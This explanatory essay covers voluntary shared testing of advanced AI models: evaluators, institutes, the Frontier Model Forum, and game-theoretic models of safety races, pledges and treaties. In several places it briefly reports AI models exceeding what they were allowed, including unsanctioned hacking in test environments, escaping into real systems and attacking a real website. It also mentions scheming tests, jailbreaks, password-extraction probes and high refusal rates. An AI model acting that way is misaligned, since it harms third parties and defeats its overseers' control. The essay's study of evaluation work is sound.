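# Voluntary participation in shared evaluation and simulation standards for AI

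## Who shares tests of AI systems, and on what terms

Companies that build advanced AI systems and governments that worry about them increasingly test those systems with the same methods and share some of their findings. Most of this happens in voluntary regimes, which no law obliges anyone to join, though the pressure to join may be strong. However, the European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to test those models by standardised methods, as Dave, Truong and colleagues note in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

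The system being tested is usually a model, the trained core of a product such as ChatGPT. A model's abilities depend on its weights, the numbers learned during training. Full openness means publishing the weights, which lets anyone run and inspect the model. Meta did this with its Llama models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell access through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers. The weights stay on machines the company controls.

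### Evaluations, environments and standards

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A simple one is a scored list of tasks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the independent evaluator Irregular reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 short hacking challenges at least once.

A simulated environment is an artificial setting in which an AI system acts while evaluators record its actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a mock company network called Zero Energy and tested whether models could break into it. The network had solid security controls and no deliberately planted weak spot, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). To turn an environment into an evaluation, someone must also choose the task, the number of attempts and the scoring, so two evaluators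 could use the same mock network to measure quite different things.

A shared standard is a test method, environment or reporting format that several organisations agree to use so that they can compare their results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, provides a loose example. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, its members agreed in 2025 that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and include estimates of uncertainty, but they did not agree on how flexible a common report template should be.

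### Methods, environments, results and access

"Sharing tests" may mean sharing the method, the environment, the results, or access to the model itself. Only the last raises the question of how much access an outsider gets to the model's weights.

Governments and companies can easily share methods for testing AI without publishing model weights. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free toolbox for testing whether models deceive, flatter or cooperate with harmful requests. According to Anthropic, one AI model, the auditor, simulates a scenario around the model under test, and another, the judge, scores the transcript. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had built Petri on Inspect, a testing framework from AISI, a government body. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how AISI then used Petri to test GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI, a rival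 of Anthropic, released it.

An organisation can also distribute a test environment as software, or keep it and test developers' models there. AISI has reported results for three OpenAI models on Zero Energy and expects to test other developers' models in future. Developers whose models are all tested on the same network share an environment, even if none of them has a copy.

Results are the easiest thing to share. Irregular published GPT-6 Astra's success rates on a harder set of tasks, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The model's success rate was 63% on the easy tasks and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a task in the top difficulty class. Readers can learn a good deal from these figures, but nothing that would help them rebuild the model.

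Results need not go to everyone in the same detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the site of ISED, Canada's industry ministry, recommends withholding details that would enable misuse or spoil the test. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed telling governments about a developer's training runs and training techniques, but giving rival developers and independent experts only information on risks, harms and safeguards. They concede that the two kinds of information are hard to separate, since techniques that make a model safe often also make it better.

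Testers get different levels of access to AI models. An ordinary API customer can test a model without seeing its weights, but any safeguards the developer has added still apply. For its Zero Energy test, AISI had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026 with the cyber safeguards switched off, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

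A developer can publish its test methods, let others use its test environments and report its scores without giving outsiders access to an unreleased model. But this makes its results less credible, because outsiders have only the developer's word that it ran the test as described and reported every run.

### The participants

Developers know the most about their AI systems because they see user data, commercial figures and the results of their own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Dave and colleagues point out that regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and have to act on public scores, incident reports and press coverage. Much of the argument for shared testing is based on this gap in information.

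Governments have set up institutes with their own technical staff to study AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, says it had studied more than 30 advanced systems within about two years. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute.

Independent evaluators include companies and nonprofits such as Irregular and SecureBio. SecureBio specialises in biological risks and has tested several models before release. An evaluator that takes fees from the company it examines has a reason to be lenient. In response, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group concerned with third-party testing, created a standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions on matters such as access to the model, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside. SecureBio has adopted principles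 that build on AEF-1. Anthropic gave a similar reason for handing Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, saying that people would more readily accept results from a tool that no AI company controls.

Standards bodies turn practice into written procedure. In the United States, the main one for AI testing is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses CAISI. When NIST circulated the outline of a testing standard in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, sent advice. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommends that NIST draw on emerging practices, including ones the Forum had itself written up. That is sensible, since the Forum's members have run more of these tests than almost anyone, but it also means that developers help to write the standard by which others will judge them.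 The Forum cautiously supports outside testing. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes it as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide when it is appropriate.

### How the arrangements began, 2023–2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first prominent promises about testing on 21 July 2023. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the seven companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to report publicly on what the systems could and could not do. In the same document, they promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft.

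Kolt and colleagues explain that an executive order President Biden issued later that year legally required developers to give the federal government their red-teaming results, at first for any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That requirement lasted until 2025.

On 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring outside evaluation before and after release. They planned to share the results when it was safe and to "develop in due course shared standards", according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Britain launched its institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the summit.

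The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, brought in a wider group. Sixteen companies signed up, including Zhipu.ai from China, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Samsung from South Korea. No Chinese company or government had taken part in the Bletchley testing session. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework setting out the level of risk it considered intolerable. A company that could not bring a model's risk below that level would not develop or deploy the model. The wording on outside testing was softer. Companies would consider results from independent evaluators and governments "as appropriate", and could withhold from the public any information that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They would still share more detail with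 trusted bodies, such as their home governments.

The first American testing agreements followed on 29 August 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The parties did not publish the text. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) pointed out that the announcement mentioned no consequence for a company that ignored the testers' findings. It also quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had that spring called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement".

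The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has since changed its name, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced plans for the network in Seoul, TIME reported. Its ten founding members wanted to harmonise their approaches and avoid duplicating work. Before the meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had completed a pilot test of Llama 3.1 405B, described in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*. They tested the model's academic knowledge, its command of several languages, and whether it made things up when working from a given text. Meta had published the model's weights, so access was not an obstacle, but the teams found that small differences in how they ran a test could affect the result.

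### Matching the others, and paying for them

That finding illustrates a coordination problem, in which each party gains by matching the others. Suppose two institutes must each choose a report format. Each gets 3 points if their results are comparable, plus 1 point if it keeps its current format. If both use the first institute's format, the first gets 4 points and the second gets 3. If each keeps its own, both get 1. The second institute may prefer its own format, but it will stay with the common one without enforcement, because leaving would cut its score from 3 to 1. The difficulty is agreeing on a format, and a meeting, a respected convener or a popular piece of free software may be enough to achieve that. Dave and colleagues call benchmarks, the standard test sets of AI research, some of the field's most influential "coordination devices", because each one gives researchers a common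 idea of what counts as progress.

Revealing bad results is a public-good problem. A public good benefits everyone, including those who did not help to provide it, so each party gains by leaving the work to others. Suppose each of two developers has found a dangerous flaw in its own model. A developer that publishes its flaw loses 3 points through embarrassment and lost sales, while the other gains 4 points because it can now look for the same flaw. If both publish, each comes out 1 point ahead. But whatever the other does, each is 3 points better off keeping quiet, so neither publishes and neither gains anything. An agreement to publish does not hold by itself, because each developer still gains by breaking it.

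Paying for tests has the same structure. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, set it out in a short model. Let $I$ be the money someone invests in a test, $B$ the test's validity (how well its scores track real ability), $V(B)$ the value of that validity to society and $C(I)$ the cost. Society does best if investment continues until the last dollar brings in exactly what it costs:

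$$V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I)$$

A private producer captures only a fraction $\alpha$ of the value, so it stops earlier, where

$$\alpha V'(B)\,\frac{\partial B}{\partial I} = C'(I).$$

The shortfall can be large. If spending $I$ million dollars on a test creates $20\sqrt{I}$ million dollars of value, society gains the most when the producer spends 100 million, but a producer that captures half the value will spend 25 million.

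The result follows directly from the assumption that $\alpha$ is below one, and the model does not specify how far below. For some tests $\alpha$ may be high. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it had reason to build the tool even if nobody else used it. Developers have less reason to pay for tests that do nothing for their own products. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) quotes an interviewee at one developer who said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This is one person's account, and it concerns social impacts such as bias and environmental harm, but it fits what the model predicts.

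The cost of tests also recurs. Esposito and Zhang argue that a test item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the limit of what the best models can do, and that it loses value as models improve or as its answers leak into training data. AISI's mock networks show how quickly this can happen. According to AISI, in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier one, a 32-step attack on a weakly defended company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, but by December GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 runs. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, whom Constantin quotes.

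One remedy is to restrict who can use what developers share. Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute safety information receive any from the others. In the example of the two flaws, a developer that kept quiet would lose the 4 points it hoped to collect, so it would do better by publishing to the group. The rule works only for information that the group can withhold. Once tests or tools are on the open internet, anyone can use them, and *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that the communities maintaining them can do little to punish free-riders beyond social exclusion. Funding for open tests and tools has to come from governments, philanthropy, or a company that wants the tool anyway.

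In practice the two problems overlap. A common reporting format makes it easy to see whose model did worst, so a developer that expects to come last has a reason to prefer its own format. It may present this preference as a technical disagreement about templates, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from an honest disagreement.

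## What a company gains and loses by taking part

A developer that reveals a flaw in its model hurts itself and helps its rivals, so concern for the industry as a whole will rarely persuade it to join shared testing. It needs benefits of its own that outweigh the disadvantages.

### The gains

The most obvious gain is expert testing that the company does not have to build itself. AISI built Zero Energy at public expense, and a developer that gives AISI access to a model learns how the model behaves in it. Outsiders may also know things that the developer's staff do not. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) gives the example of cybersecurity, where specialists have been exchanging information about threats for longer.

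Outside testers also find flaws. On 3 August 2026, AISI told OpenAI that AI models had gone beyond the limits of a routine hacking test, whose instructions named several systems as out of bounds. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. Findings like these are most useful before release, while the developer can still change the model or its safeguards. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found unsanctioned attacks in simulations.

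Customers may trust a tested model more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited, and argues that greater transparency can build public trust. The survey does not show that outside testing attracts customers, though, and customers may read the results as a list of warnings. After OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, VentureBeat used the findings to advise businesses on what to add to their own checks of GPT-5.

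Companies that help to run a testing scheme can shape its rules. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies plan to model the body on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would write common rules for pre-release tests and incident reports, and decide how outside auditors qualify.

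The AI safety organization that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to set up would decide which models need testing, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Meta and many developers of open models would probably escape the first round. Some people in the industry nevertheless fear that the standards would create a barrier to competitors who had no part in writing them. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has similarly charged that safety scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

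Taking part may also help a company avoid stricter law, since a government has less reason to write its own standards if working ones already exist. Events in 2026 only partly fit this explanation. In July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating AI, and they agreed on independent testing and a US-led body (Constantin, 2026, *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*). Stan reports that the companies turned to a body of their own after a draft White House order stalled. 李 adds that the White House had told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If so, a shared standard may bring government oversight closer. But a company that wants regulation can still prefer a kind it helped to design.

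### The costs

Outside testing can delay a release, though perhaps not by much. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release. A test that goes wrong can take more time. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced in summer 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards.

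Shared schemes also take up the time of highly paid people. The Frontier Model Forum members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what their agreement to share safety information should cover before the members agreed to it in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

A company may worry that testers will leak its secrets. One answer is to show different readers different versions of a document. When Anthropic (2025) published a report on the risks of Claude Opus 4, it removed passages that would have helped people misuse AI or revealed commercially sensitive information, but it showed the full text to METR, a research nonprofit that reviewed it. This protects the secrets from the public and competitors, but only if METR's staff don't leak them.

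The risk of embarrassment from outside testing is harder to control. In one test by the evaluator Irregular, OpenAI's models mistakenly had internet access. Their assigned target was fictional, but it shared its name with a real website, which the models hacked, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A source told Axios that the companies involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. A shared written procedure might have prevented the break-in, so the incident supports common standards as well as showing a drawback of outside testing.

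The break-in also shows how a test could create legal trouble, because the website's owner had not agreed to take part. Sharing the results carries other legal risks, because rivals that exchange information must stay within competition law and a plaintiff may use a written record of a known flaw in a lawsuit. The Frontier Model Forum wants clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share. Bommasani and colleagues recommend safe harbours that shield outside evaluators from legal action, but these would do little for a developer that admits a flaw.

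A week's delay does a company little harm if every other developer accepts the same delay, but a lot if the company is the only one to accept it.

### A race between two firms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this kind of competition mathematically. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler version, in which two firms race over many rounds towards a large prize, such as market dominance.

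In each round a firm plays SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE means following safety precautions, which costs $c$ and moves the firm forward one step. UNSAFE means ignoring them, which costs nothing and moves the firm forward $s$ steps, where $s$ is greater than 1. The firms also divide the round's market income, $b$, in proportion to their speed. A firm's income from one round is therefore:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
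|---|---|---|
| **Firm plays SAFE** | $\frac{b}{2} - c$ | $\frac{b}{s+1} - c$ |
| **Firm plays UNSAFE** | $\frac{sb}{s+1}$ | $\frac{b}{2}$ |

Han and colleagues set $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and $s = 1.5$. Two safe firms then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe firms earn 2 each. If one is safe and the other is not, the safe firm earns 0.6 and the unsafe firm 2.4.

These sums are tiny beside the final prize, $B$, which is worth 10,000. It goes to the first firm to complete $W = 100$ steps, and firms that finish together share it. Spread over the race, the prize is worth $B/W = 100$ per round to a safe firm that wins alone. An unsafe firm finishes in fewer rounds, so the prize is worth $sB/W = 150$ per round to it. But cutting corners may cause a disaster, with probability $p_r$, and then the firm that took the risk loses everything. Here are the average payoffs per round when each firm sticks to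 one choice throughout:

| | Rival always SAFE | Rival always UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm always SAFE** | $\frac{B}{2W} + \frac{b}{2} - c$ | $\frac{b}{s+1} - c$ |
| **Firm always UNSAFE** | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{W} + \frac{sb}{s+1}\right)$ | $(1-p_r)\left(\frac{sB}{2W} + \frac{b}{2}\right)$ |

Suppose the probability of disaster is 0.5. If both firms are safe, each gets 50 + 1 = 51. If both cut corners, each gets 0.5 × (75 + 2) = 38.5, so they are better off if both are safe. But if only one cuts corners, it gets 0.5 × (150 + 2.4) = 76.2, while the safe firm gets only 0.6. Each firm therefore does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, and both end up with 38.5.

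*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that copying a rival's last move does not help keep firms safe in a race to develop AI, although it can sustain cooperation in many other repeated games. A firm that starts safe is already behind by the time it retaliates, and the prize for winning the race matters far more than the income from any later round.

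Private and common interests conflict when the risk $p_r$ lies between $1 - 1/s$ and $1 - 1/(3s)$, or about 0.33 and 0.78 in the example. At lower risks, both firms do better if both cut corners. At higher risks, safe behaviour spreads without help, because firms in the model copy whoever is doing well.

Near the top of the risk range, the problem becomes one of coordination. At a risk of 0.7, a firm that is sure its rival will stay safe will also stay safe, because that yields 51 and cutting corners yields 45.7. A firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to do either will still cut corners, because it expects 34.4 from doing so and 25.8 from staying safe. Credible evidence that the rival is being careful could solve this problem.

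The model concerns safe development in general, so applying it to shared testing requires interpreting SAFE as "spends time and staff on shared tests". On this reading, the speed advantage from skipping the tests may be very small. Saving four days out of two hundred would make $s$ about 1.02. Yet with a disaster risk of 0.1, cutting corners against a safe rival would still have a payoff of about 94, compared with 51 for staying safe, because in the model the firm that finishes even slightly earlier takes the whole prize. In practice, several companies sell leading AI models at the same time, so a four-day delay is unlikely to hurt any of them that much. The model therefore probably exaggerates the temptation to skip a short test, although it may fit a long one when being first matters a great deal.

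### Pledges with penalties

In Han and colleagues' 2021 paper, two firms each decide before the race whether to promise to be safe, and the agreement takes effect only if both promise. If a firm promises and then cuts corners, the other firm or an outside institution may penalize it by slowing it down. A firm that openly refuses to promise faces no penalty.

Refusing to promise is less attractive than it looks, because the firms that matter most in the model act safely only with partners that have also promised. In the example with a disaster risk of 0.5, a firm that refuses and cuts corners faces a rival that also cuts corners, so it gets 38.5 instead of the 76.2 it would get against a safe rival. Two firms that promise to act safely and do so get 51 each, minus the cost of making the agreement.

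A firm would still gain by promising and then cheating if nobody punished it. In one version of the model, the penalty cuts the cheating firm's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, while the firm that imposes it slows from 1 to 0.7 and stays ahead. In another, punishing cuts the honest firm's speed to zero, and some cheats survive. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheating firm's public reputation as one effective penalty.

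In the model, penalising only firms that broke a safety pledge increased safety where private and common interests conflict. It also left firms free to take risks where the model assumes that risk-taking benefits everyone. Penalising every unsafe firm, whether or not it had pledged, discouraged those useful risks too. Han (2022) compares the approaches in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* and again favours penalties only for those who made a commitment.

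The result depends on the strong assumptions that firms can see when a partner cheats and that the penalty slows the cheater down. The 2024 American testing agreements had no announced consequence, even for ignoring the testers' findings, so they resemble the pledge without the penalty. To discourage refusal, the model also requires firms to drop their own precautions when a rival refuses to promise, which is an unpleasant condition.

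The warning about excessive regulation also depends on the assumption that a disaster ruins only the firm that took the risk. If a dangerous model harms people outside the race, risk-taking that suits both firms may be bad for everyone else, and penalties for all unsafe firms look much better. Assuming only two firms seems to matter less, since Han and colleagues say that races with more firms lead to the same broad conclusions.

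### Benefits for members only

Han and colleagues write in their 2020 paper that one way to penalise a careless firm is to refuse to share with it. A group that has something worth sharing can also attract members by refusing to share it with outsiders.

In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, the political scientists Potoski and Prakash describe voluntary environmental programmes as clubs. A club good is one that many members can use without using it up, but that the club can withhold from outsiders. For environmental programmes, the main club good is a favourable reputation. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they say that members bear the cost of producing public goods, such as a cleaner environment, and share the club's reputation in return.

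Suppose that following a programme's rules costs a company 5 and brings it operational improvements worth 3. The company would lose 2 by following them alone, so it will not. If membership also brings a reputation worth 4, the company gains 2 by joining. The theory therefore focuses on how much more a company gets as a member than it would by doing the same work outside the club.

Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their compliance with government regulations, so membership apparently changed some behaviour. A voluntary programme can lose this effect if it relaxes its rules to attract more members, and companies that mainly want the reputation will be the keenest to join.

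The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing to such a club in AI. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023. By June 2026 its members also included Amazon and Meta, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Meserole (2026). The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes the 2025 agreement as covering weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to attack or manipulate them, and dangerous capabilities. Dangerous capabilities include those that could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

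The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have since shared security flaws, safety procedures and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. A collection of jailbreaks is an almost perfect club good, because any number of members can use it to fix their own models and the Forum can keep it from everyone else. The Forum's published guidance gives companies less reason to join than the jailbreaks do, because non-members can read it too.

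Members probably gain less from the Forum's reputation than from its information. Outsiders cannot easily tell which members share important findings and which contribute little, so a company gets no extra credit for sharing more. Keeping the information from non-members makes membership valuable but harms everyone else, because a developer outside the Forum may release a model with a flaw that all six members already know how to fix.

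### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, all of which were already on sale. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public API (OpenAI, 2025), and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would otherwise have blocked the test prompts.

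In one of OpenAI's tests, the model received a secret password in its standing instructions and then a series of prompts designed to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was low when they did answer. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more things up.

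OpenAI also tested for scheming, such as deceiving the user. In these tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering than when it did not. Anthropic, in turn, tested OpenAI's models. By OpenAI's account, o3 was robust in many difficult scenarios, but there was room for improvement in other areas, including how far OpenAI's models cooperated with misuse and flattered users.

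OpenAI gained scenarios that it had not thought to test, including some about whistleblowing. It also learned that the automatic grader for one set of jailbreaks made mistakes, and once it allowed for them, Claude did as well as o3. A company that runs a test only on its own models might never notice such mistakes. Anthropic got a competitor's measurements of how easily people could jailbreak Claude and how often it refused to answer.

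The results are a poor guide to which company's models were safer, and OpenAI warned against exact comparisons. In one test, OpenAI took prompts that people had written to attack particular OpenAI models and reused them on the other models, which gave Claude an advantage.

The exercise was also a fairly small burden for both companies. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run, and neither company had to delay a release. By the time they published their findings on 27 August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and could say that the new model improved on several of the weaknesses. The findings still caused some embarrassment. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan* had a headline about terror attacks and blackmail. A bad result for a model days before its launch would have been much more damaging.

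The two companies remained rivals throughout. On 1 August, after the tests but before publication, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its terms of service by using Claude's coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5. The Decoder reported that Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations but did not say whether OpenAI would still qualify. Safety testing is hard to separate from competitive use, because a company that tests the safety of a rival's model also learns how good the model is.

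## What a government gains and loses by taking part

Governments that share tests risk showing rivals how good their countries' models are. Governments have more at stake than companies because a model's abilities can matter to national security. The gains and losses differ greatly between countries, since only a few have companies that build leading models.

### Countries with and without leading developers

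The main gain is early warning. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that, until recently, governments learned about a new leading model only when its developer announced it or chose to tell them beforehand. A government that tests a model before release has some time to prepare, and could, for example, tell hospitals to fix software flaws that the model could exploit.

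These warnings are imperfect. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that nobody can foresee every way an AI system could cause harm, and that changing the wording of a prompt can change a score significantly. It quotes AISI's view that tests cannot currently act as a "certification" that a system is safe. A high score can also mislead, because a model that answers biology questions well may still be little help to an amateur trying to build a weapon.

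Countries without leading AI developers are exposed to harm from foreign models but have little power to demand access to them. By working with other institutes, they can get methods and findings that would take them years to produce alone. They can offer something in return, such as testers who speak languages that American and British staff do not.

Countries with leading developers have less need for other countries' results, but Thurnherr (2025) argues in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes gain by sharing with the International Network. If foreign institutes adopt similar methods, British and American companies face fewer conflicting demands. Common standards also give developers less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Both institutes have limited staff, so they benefit when others can take on part of the work.

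Thurnherr warns that sharing the work can go too far, because some results need checking by several institutes, and if everyone in the field uses the same methods, they may all miss the same things. In the 2024 pilot test of Llama 3.1, for example, a team working alone might not have noticed that small differences in procedure affected the results.

Britain is an intermediate case. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American. AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so technical skill can apparently earn a government access that it could not demand. Skill also brings influence. Anthropic built Petri on AISI's Inspect, so a British public body's design decisions affect how an American company tests its models.

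A government can easily lose this access. An institute that passes a company's secrets to too many people may lose the company's cooperation, and without legal powers it can do little about that. A leak could also help a rival state catch up or help criminals misuse a model. Countries without leading developers have fewer such secrets to lose. They mainly give up staff time and some independence, because a country that adopts another country's tests also adopts that country's judgement about which dangers matter.

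### What the institutes should share

Thurnherr's framework for deciding what to share has two main tests: whether the information is commercially sensitive, and whether a leak would speed up AI development or threaten national security. Institutes should share low-risk information by default, decide unclear cases one by one, and keep the most sensitive information out of the International Network, though they might still share it with a close ally.

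| Information | Benefit of sharing | Main risk | Thurnherr's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lessons about running an institute; research plans | Other institutes develop faster and duplicate less work | Low | Share by default |
| Standards for evaluation and risk management | Institutes agree more on how to test and what results mean | Low | Share by default |
| Testing software, such as Inspect | More institutes can contribute tests | Low | Share by default |
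| Definitions of an AI incident | A common reporting system becomes easier to build | Low | Share by default |
| Detailed test methods | More institutes can test for dangerous abilities | Criminals could use the methods to bring out those abilities | Decide case by case |
| Test results, after a model's release | Institutes agree more on what current models can do | The developer may object | Decide case by case |
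| Forecasts of abilities and risks | Governments can prepare | A forecast could show criminals which model is worth stealing | Decide case by case |
| Test results, before release | Governments get an early warning | Competitors and rival states could learn from a leak | Keep out of the network |
| Reports of break-ins at AI companies | Governments can prepare for misuse of a stolen model | Attackers could learn where a company is weak | Keep out of the network |
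| Model weights and other trade secrets | Other institutes could study the model closely | Theft could give away the developer's lead | Keep out of the network |

Thurnherr advises against sharing results before a model is released, which is when a warning would be most useful. Countries without leading developers would therefore get general methods freely but urgent findings late. The advice makes sense while access depends on a company's goodwill, since the company could refuse an institute's next test after a single leak. Thurnherr accepts that goodwill will matter less if the institutes gain the power to demand information.

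An institute might partly solve the problem by sharing less detail. It could tell partner governments that a coming model is much better at finding software flaws, without naming the developer or explaining how it tested the model. Those governments could then start fixing their systems, though they could not check the claim.

### When an agreement holds without enforcement

No court can make a state join an agreement, so joining has to be worthwhile for each member. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises the economist Scott Barrett's 2003 argument that environmental treaties work when their terms make participation and compliance self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

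Suppose ten states can each pay 3.5 towards finding flaws in widely used AI models, and each contribution gives every state a benefit of 1. If $k$ states contribute, each contributor gets $k - 3.5$ and each of the others gets $k$.

| Contributors | Each contributor gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – |

If all ten states contributed, each would gain 6.5. But a state that left would gain 9, because the other nine would still gain 5.5 each and keep contributing. States keep leaving for the same reason until four remain. None of the four will leave, because the other three would then lose 0.5 each and stop contributing, and the state that left would gain nothing. A fifth state won't join, because it would gain 1.5 by joining but gains 4 by staying out. The ten states together gain 26, compared with 65 if everyone contributed.

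The group of four depends on a believable threat that the others will stop testing if one member leaves. If three members would keep testing for their own security, the fourth could leave and get a payoff of 3 instead of 0.5. A country such as Britain that would test models whatever its partners did is a useful member, but it gives the others less reason to pay.

Barrett's work also implies, discouragingly, that large groups tend to form when there is little to gain. If each contribution cost 8.5, nine of the ten states would contribute, but each contributor would gain only 0.5, and even full participation would bring each state just 1.5. If each contribution cost 1.5, full participation would bring each state 8.5, but only two would contribute.

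A common report format works differently, because a state gets little benefit from the format unless it uses it. Suppose a state loses 3.5 by switching to the format and then gains 1 for every state that uses it, including itself. A state that doesn't use it gets nothing. The fifth state to join therefore has a net gain of 1.5, the sixth has 2.5, and so on until all ten have joined, when each has a net gain of 6.5 and none wants to leave.

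Getting started is harder, since the first three states to use the format would lose money if nobody followed. If free software cut the switching cost from 3.5 to 1.5, two states would be enough to make the format worthwhile.

In shared testing, a small group of countries may pay for most of the work of finding flaws, while many more adopt a common way to report them. The number of members in a network is therefore a poor guide to how many of them contribute.

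Another way to attract members is to add a benefit that outsiders cannot have. Belfield proposes an international agency that would certify how countries regulate advanced AI, and uncertified countries could not import the most advanced chips. In the first example, if access to chips were worth 3 to each member, the fifth state would get 4.5 by joining and 4 by staying out. Any members-only benefit worth more than 2.5 would bring in all ten states.

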